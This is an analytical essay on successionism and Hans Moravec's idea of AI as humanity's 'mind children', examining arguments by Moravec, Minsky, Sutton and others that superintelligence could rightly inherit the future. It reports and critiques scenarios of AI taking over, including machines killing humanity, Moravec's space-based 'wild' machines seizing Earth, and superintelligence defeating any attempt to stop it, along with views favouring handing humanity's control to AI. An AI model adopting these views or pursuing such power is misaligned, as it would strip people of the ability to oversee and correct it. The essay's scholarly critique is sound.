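# Building superintelligence as humanity's own achievement, and the view of AI as our mind children

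## The humanist objection and the reply from human achievement

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people oppose building one because it might kill everybody. The humanist objection would apply even if the system treated people well, because once a superintelligence decides what happens, humans no longer determine their own future, however comfortably they live. Some AI researchers and technologists reply that the superintelligence would itself be a human work, perhaps humanity's greatest, so a future in its hands would still be humanity's future. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this reply its lasting image in 1988, when he called such machines our "mind children".

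The dispute has spread beyond philosophers and science-fiction readers. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in TIME, Marshall (2026) wrote that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

### What the humanist fears losing

People who make the objection often talk about stories and who writes them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor opens her 2024 book by asking what becomes of an intelligent species that stops "telling their own story", according to *The AI Mirror*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review review named after the book. In an interview with Vox, *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she complains that contempt for humanity is now seen as enlightened. But Vallor does not want humans to stay as they are. In a repost of the interview, *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she argues that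 there is no blueprint for a human being. She borrows the idea of "autofabrication", or self-making, from the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, meaning that people have to decide each morning whether to live differently or to keep the promises they have made. On this view, change does not threaten human authorship as long as humans make the changes themselves.

The humanist can rest the whole objection on humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. One can doubt that humanity was ever an author, since nobody is in charge of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) grants that humanity has no seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions dealing with one another, but it still attributes this collective capacity to humanity. People abolished slavery, for example, without any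 central body deciding for humanity, and they could change course because nothing stronger than other people stood in the way.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic means of regaining it. They add that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the power to revise the arrangement. A government that lets an AI system set interest rates, but can switch it off next year, has given up little influence.

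### Succession, handover and transformation

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take over from humanity in shaping the future. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a successionist symposium in New York for her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She describes successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans then went extinct.

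Handover is a narrower idea, in which humans give final control of the future to AI and go on living. A person can accept handover without being a successionist. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying and saw no other option once superintelligence exists. This attitude involves neither pride in an achievement nor a right of inheritance. By December 2026, the belief that humanity should make such a transfer had a name. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls it "handoverism".

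In transformation, existing people become something other than human, for example by moving their minds into machines. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes this from succession. In Torres's account, AI successionists want autonomous systems, built from scratch, to displace us, while many other Silicon Valley thinkers want the beings who inherit the future to be extensions of us, meaning enhanced or uploaded people who join the superintelligence. People also disagree about what should happen to ordinary humans afterwards. Those who hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view" want the new beings to arrive and ordinary humans to continue alongside them, while those who hold the "replacement view" want the new beings to take our place.

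Torres is a hostile critic of all these positions and labels them "pro-extinctionism". Even coexistence, Torres argues, would end in replacement, because beings who ran the world would have no reason to keep a useless species that uses up resources. This forecast of how powerful beings would behave is contestable. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) makes nearly the opposite guess, that a sufficiently advanced system could keep humans well while giving up almost nothing. The distinctions are useful whichever guess is right, and one can adopt them without adopting Torres's label.

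Transforming ourselves into the successors would keep us writing the story, and so answer the humanist objection, only if the successors were still us. Charles Rubin made this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that "we will be software". Rubin argued that a machine that thought far faster than its human original, forgot nothing and had different senses would also have different interests. The closest comparison he offered was between an adult and the baby in an old photograph, whom the adult recognises only because others say who it is. Defenders of the reply from achievement avoid this difficulty because they apply it to separately built machines that no human mind has moved into, but they have to explain in some other way why the machines' future is ours.

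Humanists also differ among themselves. Species-loyal humanism is the view that humans may put humanity's survival and self-government first because it is their own kind, without claiming that humans are the best kind. Samuel comes close to this view in writing that "we're valuable to us". Successionists often call it speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. That charge does not apply to everyone who opposes superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that rushing to build it would be ruinous, but they also say that their love for friends and neighbours does not feel so different from their love for whatever strange minds humanity might one day build (*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

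### The reply as an argument

The reply from achievement usually comes as a sentiment. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Building a mind superior to our own is a great human achievement.
2. What such minds go on to do remains humanly authored, either because humans made them or because they descend from humans.
3. Authorship or lineage is what makes a future ours, and membership of a biological species is not.
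4. So a future run by superintelligence is still ours.

Premise 1 is the part people state openly. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that we should be proud of bringing designed intelligence into the universe. But the conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Nerve gas is as much a human creation as the polio vaccine. Premise 1 gives us a reason to welcome the conclusion, and it adds the idea that the work belongs to humanity at large, not just to the company that did it.

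Premise 2 can be satisfied through authorship or lineage, which are easy to confuse. An engineer is the author of a program she writes but not its parent, and a mother is not the author of a novel her daughter writes. Showing that AI systems descend from us therefore does not show that we author what they do, and a defender who shows only descent will need premise 3 to make lineage count by itself. Some versions of the lineage route are very weak. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because the AIs had been trained on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

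Premise 3 depends on what "ours" means, and the word has at least two meanings. A future can be ours because we brought it about or because it is up to us, and these can be very different. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. If humans played that part, the future would be ours in the first sense, because we started it. The humanist's complaint was that the future would no longer be up to us, and someone could accept the conclusion in the first sense and still have that complaint.

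Successionists also make a separate argument, the value claim, which holds that the successors should inherit because they would be better than humans or would live better lives. This argument needs none of the premises above. If a wiser and happier species arrived from another star, the value claim would favour giving them the Earth, even though humans had not made them and were not related to them. If humans built a mind that was clever but no better than themselves, morally or in the life it led, the value claim would be no reason for it to inherit, but its future would still be ours by premises 2 and 3.

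In practice, people mix the two arguments. Samuel's description of successionists moves from "rightful heir", which is about lineage, to the belief that AIs could become our moral superiors, which is about merit. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, successionist ideologies present our replacement by AI as some combination of desirable, heroic and inevitable. "Heroic" is close to premise 1, and "desirable" expresses the value claim. Inevitability supports neither, since an outcome can be certain without being good or ours.

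### Three futures

It helps to try the argument on particular cases. AI runs the world in all three of these.

- **Future A.** Humans live well, but they no longer decide the course of the world and cannot take that power back.
- **Future B.** Humans die out peacefully, because they stop having children.
- **Future C.** The AI systems kill them.

Future A has a precedent in the physicist Max Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, in which a superintelligence governs and controls humans for their own benefit. Futures B and C follow a distinction between "dying-extinction", which is roughly voluntary, and "killing-extinction", which is not. Torres (2025) takes this distinction from the philosopher David Benatar in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Torres imagines a superintelligence persuading everyone that having children is wrong, after which the species dies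 out over 120 years. If the persuasion were manipulation, the extinction would hardly be voluntary, so in Future B nobody tricks or pressures anyone.

No humans are left in B and C, so the future there can be ours only if a future without us can be ours, as premise 3 allows. Some philosophers have in effect written this premise into their definitions. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants whose moral status (how much their own interests count) is at least comparable to ours, even if those descendants are not biological. Torres points out that, on Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could destroy *Homo sapiens* and take its place without causing human extinction. The same holds on Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the machine has the required moral status and counts as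 a descendant. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen and still want opposite outcomes. Anyone who chooses the wider definition is assuming, not showing, that the machine's future is ours.

Premise 3, if true, would make a different amount of difference in the two cases. In Future B nobody suffers and nobody dies early. Some philosophers hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad, so they will find nothing to regret in B whether or not premise 3 is true. Others hold a further-loss view, on which the absence of humanity is a loss in its own right. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. For someone who shares Sidgwick's view, premise 3 matters a great deal, because much of the loss goes away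 if the successors are our continuation and carry on our science, art and unfinished business.

In Future C the premise could be true, but the main wrong would remain, because more than eight billion people would have died against their will. Nearly everyone who has written on extinction, including most of those who would welcome it, agrees that this would be terrible. Being humanity's heir would not excuse an AI for killing people, just as being his father's lawful heir would not excuse a son for murdering him.

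Future A is different because humans survive and do well in it. The humanist objects to A over the loss of self-government, and that objection stands even if the successionist is right about premise 3. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues against A using the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it ever does so. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked in 1970 that if we were lucky the machines might keep us as pets, and Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets.

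Sparrow sees some merit in the reply that a friendly superintelligence could ask people what they want and then do it, but holds that consultation protects freedom only where people can stop a ruler who fails to convince them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to stop it. Readers who think of freedom simply as the absence of actual interference will be less troubled, because a superintelligence that left people alone would leave them free in that sense. But in Future A, that freedom would extend only to private life. People could choose their work and whom to marry, but they would have no say in where the world was going. Kinship with the rulers would not restore that say, just as parents whose grown children manage their affairs kindly but allow no appeal are not running their own lives.

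## Moravec's argument for mind children

Moravec made the argument in 1978, ten years before he used the phrase "mind children." He was finishing a thesis at Stanford on a robot that could see, and the work had convinced him that computers were up to a million times too slow to match human eyesight. He wrote *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) mainly to call for more powerful computers, and the science fiction magazine Analog bought it. In the last section, he asked what would happen if such computers were built.

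Moravec expected people to lose the competition with machines. Even machines no cleverer than humans would cost less to build and maintain, would work without tiring, and could live in open space, where human colonists need air, pressure and gravity. They could also work on their own design. Communities with more machines and fewer people would therefore grow faster, until people were a negligible share of the whole and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" inherited the universe. Moravec thought that making the machines benevolent would not change this outcome.

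Moravec also gave reasons to welcome the future he forecast. He wrote that we are all going to die anyway and that our only hope of immortality lies in our children and our culture, so we should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. He added that a culture that holds back its own growth is committing slow suicide, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the death of the sun will destroy it. This is a good reason to want capable offspring, but it applies to machines only if they count as our offspring, which he still had to show.

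### Culture and genes

Moravec's argument in *Mind Children* (1988) starts from the history of life. According to *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, natural selection took some three billion years to produce the roughly one billion bits of information in human DNA. Along the way it produced nervous systems that could learn, which was faster because an animal does not have to grow a new body for each new lesson. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and printing and computers sped this up again. Genes determined almost everything about our distant ancestors, but we also depend on a huge and growing store of information in brains, libraries and computers.

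The two inheritances fit together badly. In the prologue to *Mind Children*, Moravec calls us "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", which the novelist Brad Leithauser quotes in his 1989 New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA*. Moravec gave an example in *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him in Wired. He said evolution fitted us for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but we live among millions of strangers and do jobs we have to be trained for, like circus animals. The mismatch is worst at death, he argues in the book, because our genes usually survive in our relatives but much of what we spent a lifetime learning is lost.

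Moravec argues that machines could carry the cultural half of our inheritance alone. Culture still depends on living people, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once they can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he writes, our DNA "will find itself out of a job", because culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next.

The last step in the argument is that intelligent machines are our children. A review of Moravec's later book, *Robot*, in Analog (1999) summarizes the reasoning: our minds are what make us most distinctively human, so the children of our minds are our children in the more important sense. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) says that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. In his own synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he admits that they could displace us from existence rather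 quickly. He is less alarmed than most people because he regards them as "ourselves in more potent form". He concludes that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

The early steps are reasonable as a description of where information is kept. But carrying culture is not enough to make something our child, since an encyclopedia does that too. Moravec also needs machines to think and develop the culture further, and he needs whatever does this to count as our offspring, a claim that the economist Robin Hanson later defended at more length. The appeal to parental feeling is a further difficulty, because parents want their children to outdo them but rarely think this obliges them to get out of the way. Parents ordinarily die of age or illness, not because their children have displaced them. The wish to see one's children flourish also comes largely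 from the biological half of the halfbreed, so Moravec is relying on an evolved instinct to recommend a future without biological humans.

### Minds as patterns

In 1978, Moravec also proposed that "the egomaniacs among us" join the machines. He thought genetic engineering would not be enough and wanted to get the mind out of the brain altogether. In 1989, he argued that a genetically improved human would be a second-rate robot, still made of protein and thinking with slow neurons, and that only "human chauvinists" would prefer one.

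In the 1989 version of the operation, you lie awake with only your skull numbed. A robot surgeon lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of your brain, maps the top layer of cells and writes a program that responds to signals as those cells do. Then it gives you a button. While you press the button, the rest of your brain receives the program's output instead of the cells', and if the program is good you notice no difference. When you are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle cells and starts on the next layer. By the end your skull is empty and your old body dies. Your mind, which has not lost its train of thought, now runs on a computer that the surgeon connects to a new body.

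Moravec sets out the theory behind the operation in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), which contrasts two views of what a person is, which he calls body identity and pattern identity. Under body identity, a person is the stuff of one particular body, so a perfect copy elsewhere is an impostor. Under pattern identity, a person is the pattern and process going on in that body. Anything that preserves the process preserves the person, and "the rest is mere jelly." He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books it appears in.

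Moravec accepts some strange consequences of this view. Suppose a machine scans you, takes you apart and builds two copies. If someone destroys one immediately, he says, nobody has died, because everything you might have thought or done is still possible. But if both copies live for a year first, he says destroying one is murder, because by then they are two different people.

Pattern identity removes one barrier between people and machines, because it implies that what a mind is made of doesn't matter. Moravec expects most of the other barriers to disappear too. People transferred into machines would think a thousand times faster, edit themselves and trade memories, until each remembered mostly what had happened to somebody else. Competition would keep forcing changes that nobody had chosen. So in the very long run, he argues, it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our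 heritage alone or together with copies of us, because either way the results will be "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves".

In Moravec's argument, succession and transformation look like one event. In the abstract of his 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he writes that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on your point of view.

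For anyone alive at the time, though, these are very different events, because you wake up in the new body in only one of them. Pattern identity implies this difference. A robot that engineers design from scratch has never carried the pattern of anyone's mind, so by Moravec's own test it is not a continuation of anyone. He seems to have felt this himself. In *After Life* he calls it disappointing to be "grandly upstaged" by our artificial progeny, and offers the operation as the remedy.

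The argument from the very long run also proves too much. If competition eventually erases every trace of a mind's origin, then robots built by another species would end up the same as ours, and the future would be no more ours than theirs. We could not claim to be its authors, since Moravec says the two routes converge because we will not have shaped the result.

### The 1994 scenario

In the 1994 talk, Moravec also described how humans and machines would live together during the transition, a subject he later covered in more detail in *Robot*. He expected "universal robots", general-purpose machines that run different programs for different chores, to pass through four generations of about ten years each. He measured their computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

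| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | reptile | getting around, perceiving and handling objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | mammal | learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | primate | simulating the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | human | reasoning |

A first-generation robot would follow its program rigidly and have, in Moravec's words, "the personality of a washing machine". The second generation would have built-in modules that rewarded some actions and discouraged others, so an owner could train it by saying "good" and "bad". A third-generation robot could rehearse a task in simulation many times before trying it, and could learn a job by watching someone do it. The fourth generation would add reasoning. If told that water was running in the bathtub, it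 would work out that the tub would overflow and turn off the tap. It could also accept goals as broad as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and from then on robots would design their own successors.

Moravec expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing first, leaving most people to provide services to one another. Because robots don't buy services, money would pile up with the owners of the robot industries, and the service workers would have trouble earning enough to live on. But the workers could still vote, and he expected them to tax the robot companies and pay themselves pensions. "We will retire the entire human race," he told the artist Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He thought the retirement age would be lowered step by step until it reached birth.

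Moravec predicted that by about 2050, fully automated companies would do all the essential work, and voters' main job would be to keep the pensions coming. He saw no reason to give robots the vote, and thought there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, whereas engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving. He pointed to worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as natural examples.

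He also wanted the law built into the companies themselves. A company's mind would have powerful modules for planning and much simpler ones that determined which outcomes it found desirable. Humans would write the law into the simpler modules, perhaps all of corporate law along with human rights and antitrust rules, as a more elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A company made this way would not want to cheat. Moravec admitted that it might interpret the rules creatively, so the rules would need a period of tuning. Because rogue companies might still appear, he added "police" clauses that would make law-abiding companies join forces against them.

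Humans could improve their health, looks and intelligence within broad human bounds, but anyone who wanted to go further, for instance by becoming a robot, would have to give up the vote, their pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom and a severance payment large enough to set up home in space. Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes", short for ex-humans. He also uses the name for ex-companies, research divisions left running in space after their parent firms on Earth have failed.

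Among the Exes, ex-humans start out free of human law, and the laws built into ex-companies lose importance as the machines alter themselves without instructions from voters. Moravec pictures the solar system filling with Exes that trade, merge, divide and sometimes eat one another. He does not expect them to be monsters, because a being that lives for ages among others with long memories benefits from a reputation for decency. To stay stable, each might divide its mind into a design that it changes often and a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changes. Constitutions that worked would spread, and others would die out with their owners. Through this Darwinian selection, he writes, constitutions would become both the DNA and the moral code of that world. It is an open question whether principles that humans wrote would still count as human authorship after selection had changed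 them.

Moravec's argument contains two scenarios that conflict with each other. On Earth, humans keep what the humanist cares about, since they vote, set the rules and can change them. This is better than Future A, where people live well but no longer decide. But it also means keeping their mind children as servants without a vote, which fits poorly with giving offspring every advantage. In the synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec softens this by comparing "tame" superintelligences to grown children whose elderly parents have persuaded them to look after them, but he immediately adds that the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

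The wild ones would eventually come back to Earth. Platt told Moravec that a system needing a second set of rules for robots that broke the first seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He also said that the intelligences in space would one day want the planet for their own purposes, that humanity would not last long under those conditions, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". The pensioners' vote therefore delays an outcome that looks much like Future C, in which the AI systems kill everyone.

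Moravec did not see it that way because of pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern. He told Platt that the machines would be interested in us as their past and could reconstruct human society down to the atom. In an excerpt from his next book that accompanies the interview with Blair, he describes an expanding cyberspace that records everything it consumes, including whole planets of life, whose creatures go on living inside it unaware that they have become simulations. The people among them have survived if pattern identity is true; otherwise, the machines have killed everyone and kept an accurate model.

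### Minsky's version

Minsky took up Moravec's phrase "mind children" in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Scientific American, 1994). Surgeons already replace worn-out organs, and he expects engineers eventually to find ways to replace every part of the body, and then of the brain, with machinery built atom by atom. By doing this, he writes, we will make ourselves into machines. He therefore sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace us, because the question divides the world into "us" and "them". He prefers Moravec's suggestion that we think of future machines as our children in that way.

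By this route, transformation comes first. If every part of you is replaced by something better and you remain yourself throughout, there is no separate "them" to take over. But Minsky soon writes about a different kind of mind children, which we would design to think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute might seem as long to them as a year does to us. He asks how many of them we should produce, what they should know and "who should decide their attributes". People don't ask such questions about their own future selves. His closing answer, that robots will inherit the Earth "but they will be our children", brings back the division between us and them that he wanted to drop, because children are separate people from their parents.

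Minsky ends by saying that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that our job is to see that their work does not end in "meaningless waste". This makes the machines heirs to all of life, with humanity as one stage among many. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to think that human lives were already long enough. His scientist friends mostly disagreed. Minsky found the majority's attitude worrying, but did not treat it as a reason to doubt the plan.

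The idea is much older than either man. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote that people were creating their own successors in machines, but he called for the machines to be destroyed, as Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* recounts.

### The first critics

John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec had worked, read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In his report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication but complained that many of the ideas about tiny computers involved wishful thinking, and said Moravec should be franker about this. He also suggested expanding the chapter "What am I?". Moravec had used the same heading in the 1986 essay for his defence of pattern identity, a part of his theory that the later critics attacked.

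Leithauser enjoyed the book and called it a tonic. His first complaint was that Moravec assumes without argument that the mind is a kind of machine. Moravec proposes to call a robot's success signals "pleasure" and its danger signals "pain", then drops the quotation marks and writes as if robots and people felt the same things. Leithauser allowed that Moravec might well be right, and that most experts would probably side with him, but thought he should not have skipped the dispute. The dispute matters to the mind children argument because few parents would make way for a child that felt nothing.

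Leithauser's second complaint was about death. He argued that mortality shapes human life so deeply that a deathless human being may not be human at all, so humanity may make itself extinct by becoming immortal. We can still respond to *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* centuries later, he said, because we share their characters' helplessness in the face of death, and much of the art we now revere would mean less to readers who did not. This casts doubt on Moravec's assurance that the machines could take along everything we consider important, since an immortal reader could store every line of *Hamlet* and still not see why the prince hesitates. Moravec's scenario offers a partial answer, because Exes that fall behind get eaten, so our successors would know something about the fear of death.

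In The New York Review of Books in February 1990, the mathematician Roger Penrose argued that the patient in the brain-transfer operation could lose awareness without noticing, whatever the computer went on to do. He reasoned that a patient might well fail to notice when a small part of the cortex stopped working, and that as the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would be left to notice anything. If Penrose is right, the button test can't show that the mind has moved, because we should expect the patient to report no difference whether it has moved or is fading out.

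Penrose also complained that Moravec ignored the philosopher John Searle, who holds that a computer could simulate everything a brain does without being conscious. If Searle is right and people hand over their authority and their bodies anyway, Penrose wrote, "insentient robots" will rule the planet. Penrose went further, arguing that computers would never achieve genuine intelligence, so humans would stay in charge. His claim about computers is much harder to believe in 2026, but the worry about consciousness does not depend on it.

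The harshest critic was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. Platt gives no argument for the verdict. Moravec wished nobody harm, and he told Platt that people would be free to buy the robots or not. But when Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. He said people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". At *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a symposium with the technologists Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil, he put the possibility of stopping such technologies at "essentially zero". This view leaves humanity with rather little credit for the result, and it is hard to reconcile with the end of *Mind Children*, where he urges people to choose their goals and guide evolution.

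Moravec rejected the charge that he was cheerfully predicting our demise. He told Platt that the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation. But a world of robots would not keep the human race in existence, as a new generation of children does, so the comparison works only for someone who already accepts that the robots are our children.

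### The forecasts in 2026

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec recalls that in 1978 he thought a crash programme might produce humanlike performance within ten years. In 1988 he predicted it for ten-thousand-dollar computers in forty years, and in 1998 for thousand-dollar computers in another forty years. He guessed that his timetable was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

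Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s. In 1989 he had estimated the whole brain's computing power at ten trillion instructions a second, and a good gaming graphics card now performs tens of trillions of simple calculations a second.

Robots are behind the schedule Moravec gave in 1994. He expected machines that tune up cars and weed lawns to be ordinary purchases by 2010, and their primate-scale descendants to be at work now. Reasoning has come early by comparison. He expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in about forty years, or by the mid-2030s, and AI systems already outdo nearly everyone in mathematics and programming.

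He was also wrong about the route to intelligent machines. He thought progress on the hardest problems would come fastest from robots that learned to see and move as animals had, and in 1989 he wrote that neural networks worked best for simple learning of the kind slugs do. The systems that now reason so well are neural networks, and much of their knowledge comes from human writing. Machines have acquired human culture more directly than he expected, and well before anyone could buy a robot that cleans a bathroom as well as a person.

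## Who defends succession today, and on what grounds

Moravec welcomed the machines because they would be our work and our children, and because he thought nobody could stop them. Most of today's defenders rely on one reason more than the others, and some of their reasons don't depend on humans having made the machines. Hanson relies mainly on the claim that they would be our descendants, while other defenders argue only that the successors would be worth more than we are. Richard Sutton comes closest to arguing that they would be humanity's own achievement.

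### Sutton's age of design

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he placed AI in the history of the universe. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, and planets can give rise to life. Sutton calls living things replicators because they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. His example is parents, who produce new intelligent beings though nobody really knows how intelligence works. Humans have now begun to design things, and they are learning to design things that are intelligent and can themselves design. In the end, AIs may simply design other AIs, and replication may stop altogether. Sutton counts this shift from replication to design as one of the four great stages of the universe, and he thinks we should be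 proud of starting it.

Design matters to Sutton because people who understand how a thing works can change it on purpose. A breeder who wants a calmer dog has to wait for several litters, but a programmer can rewrite a program in an afternoon. He also takes pride in the work because people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he regards working out what intelligence is as a great success for the humanities as well as for science.

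Today's AI systems fit this picture badly. Engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but nobody designs the finished network or fully understands it. Sutton could reply that he doesn't have these systems in mind, since he thinks large language models only mimic people and are a dead end. But the systems he would like to see, which learn continually from their own experience, would also pick up knowledge and habits that no designer had put there, so their makers would be in much the same position as parents.

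Sutton's technical views also weaken the link with Moravec. In his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods with built-in human knowledge eventually lose to those that learn for themselves with more computing power. He expects the same to happen to systems trained on human writing. Moravec saw robots as our heirs because they would carry our culture, but the successors Sutton prefers would work most things out for themselves and might inherit little of it. Someone who agrees with Sutton on both points has to argue that they are our heirs mainly because we built them.

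### From inevitability to pride

Sutton also thinks succession is inevitable. He told Patel that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and that there is no consensus about how to run the world. He expects that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

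Sutton's conclusion is broader than people usually notice, because he said that succession would be to digital intelligence "or augmented humans". If enhanced people took charge, humanity would have been transformed, which some humanists could accept. So even if Sutton is right at every step, the successors may not be separately built machines.

His starting point is also weaker than it looks. Governments don't need a shared view of how to run the world to agree not to do one particular thing. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though many of those governments agree on little else. AI would be much harder to restrain, because refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals and superintelligence has no obvious substitute, but an agreement is still possible.

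The step from intelligence to power is more plausible. It has exceptions, since politicians decided where to drop the atomic bomb that physicists had built. But the physicists were at most a little cleverer than the politicians, and a superintelligence would have a far bigger advantage. Sutton's claim seems right about systems that aim for power and are free to pursue it. Much of the debate is about whether anyone has to build such systems.

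In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton concludes that we should embrace succession "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Even if he is right that succession is inevitable, courage makes sense, because people can be brave about things they can't avoid, such as an operation. Pride is harder to justify. We are proud of what we or people close to us have done, usually when it might not have been done or might have failed. Dust deserves no credit for turning into stars, and if intelligent life leads to designed minds just as surely, humans deserve hardly any for AI.

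Sutton could answer that an event can be inevitable for a civilisation and still be an achievement for the people who bring it about. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, which suggests that somebody would have invented it soon enough, and we admire both of them anyway. This is a good defence of researchers' pride in their skill, but they could be proud and still regret the result, as some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb did. It also doesn't give everyone else a reason to welcome succession.

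Sutton says that succession could turn out well or badly, so humans may still influence when it comes, what the machines are like and what happens to people afterwards. Humanity could properly take credit for these things. But then pride depends on steering the process, which the humanist wants humans to keep doing and Sutton is wary of. He warned Patel against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because people want different futures and this leads to conflict. He would rather people worked on goals closer to home, such as their families. He applies the same attitude to policy in his abstract, where he recommends decentralised cooperation over central control based on fear.

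He also answers the humanist's complaint about losing control by saying that most people never had any. They don't influence who controls the atomic bombs, and even as a citizen he often feels that nobody controls the nation states very much. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. He has a point, but he confuses one person's share of control with the whole. A voter in a country of a hundred million has almost no influence because the other votes belong to other people. If someone abolished elections, she would lose very little, but the electorate would lose all of its influence. The humanist is worried about that collective loss.

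Sutton's argument doesn't require humans to disappear. He told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called a very important point. This requirement rules out Future C, in which the AI systems kill everyone. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable succession would be imposed on the people who don't want it.

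### Succession as humanity's purpose

Ginevra Lily Davis goes further than Sutton in her essay *The Silicon Man*. According to Teslo, Davis proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes, and she describes humans as an intermediary step, like a bootloader. Teslo thinks she sees even our extinction as part of a cosmic vocation.

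The idea that humans evolved in order to make silicon chips makes the work sound grander, but it gives humans less of a part in it. Evolution has no aim, so our making chips doesn't show that we evolved to make them. Even if something had made us for this purpose, the purpose would belong to whatever made us. A pickaxe does what it is for when somebody digs a mine with it, but the mine isn't the pickaxe's achievement. People can also turn down a purpose that others have given them, as when a woman whose parents had her to take over the farm becomes a dentist.

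### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella bases his case on the quality of the successor. He hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity, and held symposia on the subject in 2025. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In particular, he thinks the successor should be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, meaning that it keeps developing and opening up new kinds of experience and ability.

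This is the value claim, so human engineers are relevant only because they happen to be able to build such a being. The standard doesn't require humans to die out either, although neither trait concerns how the successor would treat humans.

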